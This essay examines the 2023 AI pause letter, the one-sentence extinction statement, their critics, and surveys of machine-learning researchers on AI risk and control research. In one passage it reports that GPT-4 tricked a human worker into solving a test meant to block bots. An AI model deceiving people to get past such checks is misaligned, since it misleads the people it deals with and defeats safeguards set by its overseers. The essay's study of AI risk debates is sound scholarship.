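Almost none of the 37 had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and some did not think a pause was the right step. Relatively few were mainly worried about a threat to humanity's existence. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

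These signatories mainly wanted to draw attention to the issue. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and said that a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would make it easier for cautious companies to slow down, since a firm that does so alone loses ground to its rivals.

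They worried mostly about the near future. Vardi expected large numbers of convincing phishing emails. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most that countries would adapt the models for war. Benjamin Rosman, a roboticist in Johannesburg, worried most that mass unemployment could lead to violence. Winfield was angry about the treatment of the low-paid workers who screen disturbing content. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about human extinction. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build the technology.

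Yet many of the same people were troubled by how little anyone understood the systems. Alessandro Saffiotti, a Swedish roboticist, said that developers were building systems too complex to understand and control. Barto described the same fault as in the robot vacuum cleaner example and noted that his own textbook discusses it. Barto and Winfield saw the issue as one of sound engineering, and compared AI with bridges and railways, whose designs are tested before the public uses them.

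A signature on the pause letter is therefore poor evidence that the signer feared extinction. It is somewhat better, though still weak, evidence of support for control research, because people can have ordinary reasons to want systems they can understand and correct. A professor who signed to alert regulators had not promised to supervise a thesis on alignment or to review alignment papers favorably.

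The study can't support a precise estimate. Struckman and Kupiec write that "a large majority" did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario, but they give no number. The first hundred names came largely from the institute's own invitations, and the thousands who signed later may have thought differently. People with reservations also had more reason to accept an interview than people who agreed with every line. Most interviews took place in late April and May, after weeks of public criticism of the letter that may have made some signatories keen to distance themselves from it. Struckman and Kupiec let everyone approve how the paper represented them, which guarded against misquotation but also let people soften what they had said.

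### Objections to the pause

Many people thought nobody could enforce a pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who had signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. Gates said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. The institute replied that very few companies could train such systems, and that a public promise by all of them would remove the pressure that kept each one going. In April it followed the letter with a paper for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The paper's recommendations included registering large collections of computing power and giving developers licences only after they had proved their systems safe.

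A pause was more practical than it sounds because few companies had the specialised equipment needed to train a model like GPT-4. But the letter included no way to verify a pause, and the register did not exist. Governments would have needed much of the six months just to create it.

Some people who shared the institute's fears objected that a limit at GPT-4's level would mostly restrain OpenAI, because its rivals had weaker models and could keep training until they caught up. The race might then resume with several companies at the same level, each in more of a hurry. The institute answered a related worry about foreign countries, saying that six months was too short for them to catch up. That answer does not address Google or Anthropic, which were much closer behind.

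The threshold also had problems. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The institute conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" was imprecise and suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run. This rule is workable in principle, because a developer knows that number before training starts but cannot know in advance what the model will be able to do. However, OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have known what the threshold was. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, objected that any such threshold would not restrict GPT-4 itself, although people already had many complaints about it.

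Gebru was also among those who accused the institute of exaggerating what current systems could do. Her 2021 paper on language models, written with the linguist Emily Bender and others, was the first work the letter cited. Bender called the letter "dripping with" hype and said that the paper's warnings had never been about AI that was too powerful. Reuters found four experts who were unhappy that the institute had cited their work. In a joint reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023), Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreed with some of the recommendations but wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the questions about nonhuman minds "nonsense", though he accepted that valid long-term concerns lay behind them.

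The institute admitted that it might be wrong about how soon very capable systems would arrive, but argued that the dangers did not depend on what the systems were called. Researchers had already shown that a model for finding drugs could propose chemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented GPT-4 tricking a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots.

Bender was right about the citation. Her paper supports the claim that large language models do harm, but the institute cited it for a sentence about human-competitive intelligence. The institute also wrote of "digital minds", though researchers disputed then, and still dispute, whether AI systems have minds. It was more accurate about where the technology was heading, since later models have come much closer to its description than GPT-4 did.

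A few critics thought the request was too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that solving alignment could take decades, and wanted a halt with no end date.

### The AAAI leaders' letter

In early April, 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), including Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, published their own letter. They offered what they called a "balanced perspective", beginning with AI's existing benefits in navigation, cancer screening and mail sorting. They wanted more researchers, government agencies, companies and members of the public to help manage its risks, and did not call for a pause.

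Like the 2015 letter, the AAAI leaders' statement was modest enough for almost any researcher to support. It shows that the society's leaders felt they had to address risk within days of the pause letter, and that many of them preferred milder terms. They were not neatly divided into two camps, however, since at least two former AAAI presidents, Bart Selman and Alan Mackworth, signed the pause letter.

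### What the laboratories did

No major laboratory agreed to pause. On 30 May the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported no hint of even a slowdown and said that competition had intensified. Also in May, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. In July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company.

OpenAI's case is less clear. An early version of the letter said GPT-5 was already in training. Altman said in April that this was false and that OpenAI would not start "for some time". OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the institute wanted for part of the six months, but on its own schedule and without promising anything. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the period ended in September, but this is weak evidence of restraint because such a model takes many months to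 train and test.

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) accused AI companies of recklessness and credited the letter with starting a worldwide conversation. It cited hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. These also followed ChatGPT's release, so their timing does not show how much the letter contributed. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, saw "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

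Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies. He told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, said he had supported it to publicize AI experts' growing fears and see how people would respond.

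## The May 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction

The pause letter combined a warning with a deadline and a list of policies, and many people accepted one part while objecting to another. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement whose signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It included no deadline or policies.

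### Why the text was so short

Krueger had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to another long letter. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave the New York Times a similar explanation. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), he wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific dangers or remedies. He thought that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

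In a short preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people were already discussing many urgent risks from AI, but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. The centre hoped the statement would make this easier and "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Making such concerns easier to voice bears much more directly than a training pause on whether control research could become respectable.

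The centre also avoided the pause letter's trouble with fake names. Its staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact before publishing it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The staff first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The statement then reached the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed it.

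The centre also wanted to reach politicians. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that it timed the release to coincide with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden, but it asked them for nothing specific. The Future of Life Institute made an explicit demand again in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists that text alongside the two from 2023.

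### Who signed

Roose counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers on the day of release. More than 100 of the signatories were professors of AI.

| Group | Signatories at release |
|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
| Turing Award winners | Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman |
| Authors of standard textbooks | Russell and Norvig (AI), Bengio and Ian Goodfellow (deep learning), Barto (reinforcement learning) |
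| Scientists behind famous systems | David Silver (AlphaGo), Ilya Sutskever (the GPT models) |
| University researchers | More than 100 AI professors, some of them at Chinese universities |
| People from other fields | Specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, along with philosophers, lawyers and economists |

The textbook authors' signatures may have mattered most to doctoral students, many of whom had learned the subject from their books. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, also signed the short statement, as did Altman, who had criticised the pause letter, and Horvitz, who had signed the milder AAAI letter. LeCun, Ng and Meta's leaders did not sign.

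The centre labelled each signatory either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure". It put Hassabis and Amodei in the first group, so a count of its AI scientists includes people who ran companies. The second group includes Altman and Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award for work in a different branch of computing. Like the pause letter's totals, the list cannot show what share of the field agreed.

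### What a signature meant

At a minimum, signatories seemed to accept that AI might cause human extinction and that reducing the danger deserved serious effort. DW observed that the statement did not specify what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do so. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent this century or 50 per cent within a decade. They might fear a system that escapes human control, or a terrorist who uses an obedient system to design a virus. Control research would do little about the terrorist. Signing the statement therefore did not amount to endorsing control research, which it did not mention.

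At least one signatory, the well-known computer security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He was surprised by headlines saying that experts feared extinction, and explained his view within days. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", which is what he had thought the sentence said. The sentence is easy to read this way, because most people who worry about pandemics and nuclear war do not expect either to kill everyone.

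Other signatories did not think extinction should dominate the discussion. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, spoke about harm to minorities as well as long-term catastrophe in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023). The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also signed, later argued in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's unreliable systems. That view is compatible with her signature, since the statement presents extinction as one priority among several.

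Critics complained that they could learn little about what the signatories believed from such a vague statement. One suggested asking every signatory to rate the probability of each risk on a list. That would have been far more informative, but it would also have shown how much the signatories disagreed, and many might have declined to answer. Hendrycks wanted to show that many experts were worried, and a vague sentence served that purpose better than a questionnaire.

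*Existential Risk?*, a letter the education company deeplearning.ai published a week later, expressed respect for scientists who had signed the statement but disagreed with them, calling instead for a conversation about realistic risks.

### How a list of names could end a silence

Hendrycks told Roose that people, "even in the A.I. community", wrongly thought there were only a handful of doomers, when many researchers would admit to concerns in private. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that few others do.

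The false impression that nobody is worried can persist without anyone lying. A researcher who is worried about losing control of AI hears none of her colleagues mention it. She concludes that they are not worried and keeps quiet to avoid looking foolish. Her colleagues then take her silence as further evidence that nobody is worried. The private hints that Krueger remembers from established researchers fit this pattern, though only surveys can show how common it was.

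Telling each person the truth separately might not be enough. Suppose Ana and Ben work in the same department and each privately reads a survey showing that half of their colleagues are worried. Ana doesn't know that Ben has read it, so she may still expect him to laugh at her if she raises the subject. Common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it, removes this doubt. If Hinton's name is on the front page, Ana can assume that Ben has seen it and that he assumes she has too, so she can raise the subject by asking what he thinks of Hinton.

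Connor Leahy, who ran an AI company called Conjecture, said in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the statement showed it was "common knowledge" that the threats were real. The statement could make it common knowledge that certain people had signed it, but it did not establish whether they were right.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a few people who go first can change what a whole group does. In his threshold model, each person acts once a certain number of others have acted. In an invented example, ten junior researchers are all privately worried about loss of control. Two of them will say so publicly once 2 other people have, and the other eight need 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 11 others.

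If no one speaks first, all ten stay silent, and an outsider would conclude that the field is not worried. Now suppose two senior researchers who need no encouragement speak first.

| Step | New speakers | Total who have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The two senior researchers | 2 |
| 1 | The two juniors who need 2 | 4 |
| 2 | The juniors who need 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 3 | The two juniors who need 6 | 8 |
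| 4 | The junior who needs 7 | 9 |
| 5 | The junior who needs 9 | 10 |

The last two juniors need 11 others and never speak. Eight of the ten do, although none of them has changed their mind about AI.

Nobody would have followed if only one senior researcher had spoken, or if both had spoken but the two boldest juniors had needed three others instead of two. Private opinions would be the same in either case, so public concern in a field can be a poor guide to how worried its members are. It can also overstate their worry, because some people will join a respectable crowd without being worried. Granovetter's model shows how the 2023 warnings could have broken a silence. To show that they did, someone would have had to measure what researchers privately thought and how many others they needed to see speak out first.

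The centre made signing early less frightening than it is in the model. It collected signatures privately and published the names together, so nobody had to be publicly among the first few signatories. Hesitant researchers could also learn that Hinton had agreed before deciding whether to sign.

Some signatures may matter more to a researcher than others. In an online discussion soon after the statement's release, one supporter complained that the centre was publishing new signatures too slowly. The supporter wrote that academics were unlikely to collaborate with Hinton, Russell or Hassabis, and that it would be more useful to know who at their own institution had signed. Someone helping the centre replied that a team was checking and adding names as fast as it could.

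The complaint identifies a weakness in the plan. If each of the ten juniors counts only people in their own department, two famous scientists elsewhere don't raise anyone's count, and all ten stay silent. Department colleagues also sit on hiring committees and advise students what to work on. The centre listed each signatory's institution, which helped, but most departments would have had few members on a list of about 350 people from many professions.

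### The company heads and their motives

The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei gave the statement much of its news value but also made it easier to distrust. Undark published an essay on whether the public should be concerned that the people who design and deploy AI were warning about it. Critics asked why the three executives' companies were still building the technology if the danger was so great.

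Some critics saw the statement as publicity, because a company that warns of its product's terrible power also tells investors and customers that the product is powerful. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Altman had told the US Senate in May that governments should regulate advanced AI, and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. A rich company can afford a licensing process more easily than a small rival. Altman had also threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the European Union's draft AI law, then partly took the threat back. This is consistent with wanting only convenient rules, though he may also have thought the draft was bad.

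The theory does not explain the statement as a whole. An academic had the idea, and the centre took the text to prominent experts before approaching the laboratories. The statement contained no request for licences. More than 100 professors signed it, and most of them had no large model to sell. Meta's leaders did not sign, although the company could have gained from the same publicity.

The three executives who signed the statement got credit for candour, but it did not oblige them to do anything, and they went on competing. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, even if all three were sincere.

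Their support both helped and hurt the standing of control research. Because their companies employed people to do this work, a student could reasonably infer that it offered a career. But a professor who already distrusted the companies now had another reason to see the subject as something they promoted for their own benefit.

### The charge that extinction talk crowds out present harms

The statement also revived the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Researchers who study discrimination and labour conditions argued that such talk drew both attention and funding away from their fields.

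On the day of the release, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, they wrote, and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They also asked why the centre had singled out extinction when its own preamble acknowledged other serious risks.

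Lazar and colleagues also called 2023 the year in which extinction risk from AI "went mainstream", and pointed out that the British prime minister's office had already invoked it. They wrote this on the day the statement appeared, so the statement cannot have caused the attention they described. The centre's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future.

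In June an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was doing harm today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This argument answers people who dismiss the subject as speculative, but it does not settle how to divide a limited budget, since people can take a risk seriously and still spend most of the money elsewhere.

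Most critics asserted that one concern displaced the other without explaining how. Lajoie and Sridhar offered an explanation in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written with Blake Richards and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. If prominent scientists keep talking about extinction, others will attend to it too, and something else will get less attention. Lajoie and Sridhar belong to Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio also works, so his change of mind had not persuaded everyone even there.

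The critics' argument depends on what stories about extinction displace. They are right if newspapers run such a story in place of one about a discriminatory hiring program, but research on present harms loses nothing if it replaces a story about a new telephone. That research might even gain, because readers who start to worry about one problem with AI may notice others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this view. Hendrycks also said that present harms needed attention and that societies could manage several risks at once.

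Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made a narrower version of the charge in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They wrote that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current harms. Britain had just committed £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the companies that run it and the people it affects. They did not want less work on advanced AI.

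Their complaint is more specific than most and easier to check. But companies across the technology industry made large job cuts in late 2022 and 2023, and a firm might have cut its trust and safety team even if nobody had mentioned extinction. To show that one kind of work displaced the other, a critic would need evidence that money or jobs moved between them.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the ideas of a group of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, among others. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their claim that these ideas grew out of Anglo-American eugenics and motivate the effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Gebru and Torres argue that this effort harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while talk of "safety" helps companies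 evade accountability.

An idea's history does not show whether it is true, and that applies to Russell's argument about a machine with a badly specified goal. The charge about accountability does not depend on that history, however, and it is fair against a company that discusses distant dangers to avoid questions about present ones. Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety rules. A researcher who fears loss of control could welcome that advice, because a system with one narrow task is easier to keep correctable.

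In a less hostile study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the field recruits and persuades, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They found what they call an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many members came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. In 2022 the community also received a large amount of money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange went bankrupt that November.

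Ahmed and colleagues offer another explanation for the growing influence of control research. Organisers had spent years recruiting students and finding donors, which would have had some effect even without famous signatories. The Center for AI Safety lists "field-building" among its purposes. Most scientific fields recruit in similar ways, so the finding does not discredit the research. But a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation can still be slow to notice its own mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws this lesson from the study and proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it. The extinction statement also relied on reputation, though some of that reputation came from people such as Hinton and Barto, who had made their names outside this community.

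Part of the quarrel was over the meaning of "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that a 2022 White House blueprint used the word to mean preventing unintended harm through audits, limits on data use and protection against discrimination. When a government funded "AI safety" after 2023, both groups could therefore claim that the money belonged to their subject.

### Three experiments on distraction

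Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

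The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be. The third experiment included all three kinds of rating.

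Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI capable of causing catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms showed no consistent fall:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (five-point scale) | Up 0.18 (first experiment) | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
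| Likelihood (ten-point scale) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction (second experiment) | Up 0.07, no clear effect |
| Seriousness (ten-point scale) | Down 0.42, just short of significance after correction (second experiment) | Up 0.11, no clear effect |

The correction matters because the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The only result that supports the critics, the drop in perceived seriousness, did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so.

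This is good evidence against the simple claim that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. Hoes cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments did not measure the effects of years of coverage. The researchers also chose what everyone read, so they could not test what Lajoie and Sridhar feared most, that stories about extinction may take the place of other stories.

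Research funding is even further from what Hoes and Gilardi measured. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a grant panel with money for ten projects has to reject the eleventh. A small group of donors, officials, company managers and senior academics also makes these choices. A donor could move a million dollars from one subject to another without any change in public opinion. A donor who gives to control research might also never have considered paying for work on discrimination, in which case the donation takes no money away from that work.

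Grants to the critics' organisations give a rough indication. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Gebru's institute also received a larger annual sum than before. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. The foundations had probably begun planning some of these grants before May, and the organisations might have received even more if nobody had talked about extinction. But in the months after the statement, these funders were spending more on present harms.

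## What machine-learning researchers believed before and after

Hendrycks promoted the extinction statement on the assumption that many AI researchers were privately worried and did not realise how many colleagues agreed with them. Anonymous surveys can show whether many researchers were worried. They can also show whether the 2023 warnings changed many minds, because one team asked researchers almost the same questions in the summer before the warnings and in the autumn after them.

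### Three rounds of one survey

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compare them with the first. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. In 2023 they wrote to every author they could reach from those two conferences and four other venues, and offered each one $50. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

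Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it already did. They defined this as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, rather than improving what the systems can do. This category is much wider than control research, since their examples included work on making algorithms easier to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits.

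In another question, the team asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible results for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022 the team also asked directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. One version covered AI advances in general, and another covered only "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

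| Measure | 2016 | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Wanted AI safety research prioritised more | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad result | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gave an extremely bad result at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
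| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The 69 per cent figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Grace and colleagues later gave 68 per cent.

Support for AI safety research rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, before either of the 2023 documents appeared. In a separate 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) found that 68 per cent wanted AI safety research prioritised more. If their results are comparable with the 2016 and 2022 figures, opinion had already shifted before GPT-3 came out, and more than three years before the pause letter.

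Fear of catastrophe was also common before 2023. In the 2022 round nearly half of the respondents gave an extremely bad result at least a 10 per cent chance, although a quarter gave it no chance at all. Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers the same year. Grace and colleagues report that 36 per cent of the 327 respondents to that survey thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Only about one in twenty of the target group took part, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is far more than the handful of doomers that Hendrycks said people imagined.

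Hendrycks was therefore probably right that many researchers were worried. For this to be pluralistic ignorance, they must also have misjudged how worried their colleagues were, and the AI Impacts surveys provide little evidence on that. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would overtake people, and only 10 per cent said "a lot". A researcher can judge her colleagues' views on dates correctly and still misjudge how worried they are.

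### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Between the second and third rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the two public documents appeared, and Hinton left Google. Researchers responded to at least some of this. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of surpassing people at every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. Hinton and Bengio had also shortened their timelines, and by more. But support for AI safety research rose only one or two points, and the median probability of catastrophe did not change.

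The wording of the questions explains part of this. Respondents had to assume that the machines would exist at some point, so someone who now expected them in 2047 instead of 2060 had no strong reason to give a different probability of disaster. But a nearer date makes the danger more urgent, which should have raised support for safety research, and support hardly rose.

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad result at least a 10 per cent chance fell by ten points. If the warnings had frightened the field, this share should have risen. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the fall is too large to put down to chance. The mean probability given to such a result also fell, from 14 to 9 per cent. Respondents became slightly less inclined to expect extreme results, good or bad.

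The 2022 figure is less reliable than the 2023 one because only 73 per cent of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95 per cent in 2023. If those who did not finish in 2022 were mostly unworried, the 48 per cent figure was too high and the real fall was smaller.

The 2023 round, held half a year after the pause letter, also gives some idea of how researchers felt about slowing down. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a cautious company would not fall behind its rivals. Even so, only about 35 per cent chose a slower rate, while 27 per cent chose the current one and 39 per cent a faster one.

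The surveys are evidence against the idea that Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories converted large numbers of their colleagues within a few months. The documents could still have had some effect without changing the average. They could have persuaded some researchers and annoyed others, with the two reactions cancelling out, or made researchers more willing to state a worry they already had, which an anonymous survey would not detect.

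### Whether the surveys could have missed a shift

Only 263 people answered the question about AI safety research in 2022, compared with 1,329 in 2023. Allowing for sampling error, the true change between the two years could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. A rise as large as the one between 2016 and 2022 would have been obvious, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

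The medians are even less sensitive, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 or 10. On the general question about extinction in 2023, 47 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so the middle answer was 5. On the version about inability to control AI, 51 per cent did, so the middle answer was 10. A difference of four percentage points thus doubled the median. Grace had already suggested this explanation in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noting that different people had answered the two versions. The medians do not show that researchers thought loss of control twice as likely as AI catastrophe in general, which would be impossible because the general question includes loss of control.

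The 2023 round also invited researchers from four more venues, two of which, AAAI and IJCAI, cover a wider range of AI research. To check whether this affected the results, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58 per cent of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that their opinions closely matched those of the whole sample. But the team did not follow the same individuals from one year to the next, so the check could have missed a rise in worry among established researchers if less worried newcomers entered the field at the same time.

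The response rate was 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. This is normal for a survey of this size, but it could have biased the results if worried people were more likely to take part. For 2023 the team looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Women and people in industry were underrepresented, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited.

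The shortage of senior people matters because they decide whom to hire and advise students on what to study, but their answers differed little from everyone else's. In the whole sample, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad result at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 56 per cent of authors with more than 10,000 citations and 48 per cent of people with at least 20 years in their current field.

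In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives a better reason to doubt that the results came from worried researchers choosing to respond. Some respondents said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They had no obvious reason to be drawn to the survey by its subject, yet their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent. She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond than others, but only about a tenth of respondents said AI safety was a particular interest.

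Bias of this kind also distorts a comparison less than a single result. If worried researchers were overrepresented by the same amount in both years, each figure would be too high but the change between them would be about right. The bias could have hidden a real increase in worry only if it shrank between the two rounds. Publicity could have caused that, because by late 2023 the earlier surveys were well known and people who disliked them could recognise a new one.

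The question about AI safety research has another weakness because it asks for a comparison with the present. By October 2023 governments and companies were paying more attention to the subject than in the summer of 2022, so a researcher who answered "more" both times was asking for a higher level of effort the second time. The amount of safety research that people wanted may therefore have grown somewhat even though the share answering "more" held steady at 70 per cent. However, respondents probably did not know exactly how much was going on in either year.

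### Important and hard, but no more valuable than other problems

Another part of the same survey provides the most useful evidence on whether researchers considered control research legitimate. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument that with a very capable machine "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a problem close to the centre of alignment research. They then asked how important and how hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on now, compared with other problems in AI.

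In 2023, 41 per cent of surveyed researchers called the problem of controlling advanced AI very important, and another 13 per cent ranked it among the most important problems in the field. Thirty-six per cent considered it harder than other AI problems, and 21 per cent considered it much harder. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The 2022 answers followed the same pattern. Researchers in both years rated the problem as more important, harder and more valuable to work on than researchers in 2016 had.

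These answers resemble Bengio's position before 2023, when he accepted the concern but thought other things more pressing. They would disappoint anyone who hoped the field would treat control as an emergency, but they are more encouraging about its legitimacy, because a subject can be proper science without being more valuable than others. Most machine-learning topics are about equally valuable, and students can still write theses on them.

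The answers are also consistent with the 70 per cent who wanted more AI safety research. Someone can think a problem deserves as much effort as others and notice that it gets much less. The survey also defined safety research so broadly that a respondent could want more of it while caring mainly about reliability or policy.

In 2022, 59 per cent of researchers surveyed said that concerns about future risks from AI came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. The share was still 55 per cent in 2023, even though founders of deep learning now shared those concerns. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. But researchers who attribute such concerns to misunderstanding may also be slow to take a worried colleague seriously.

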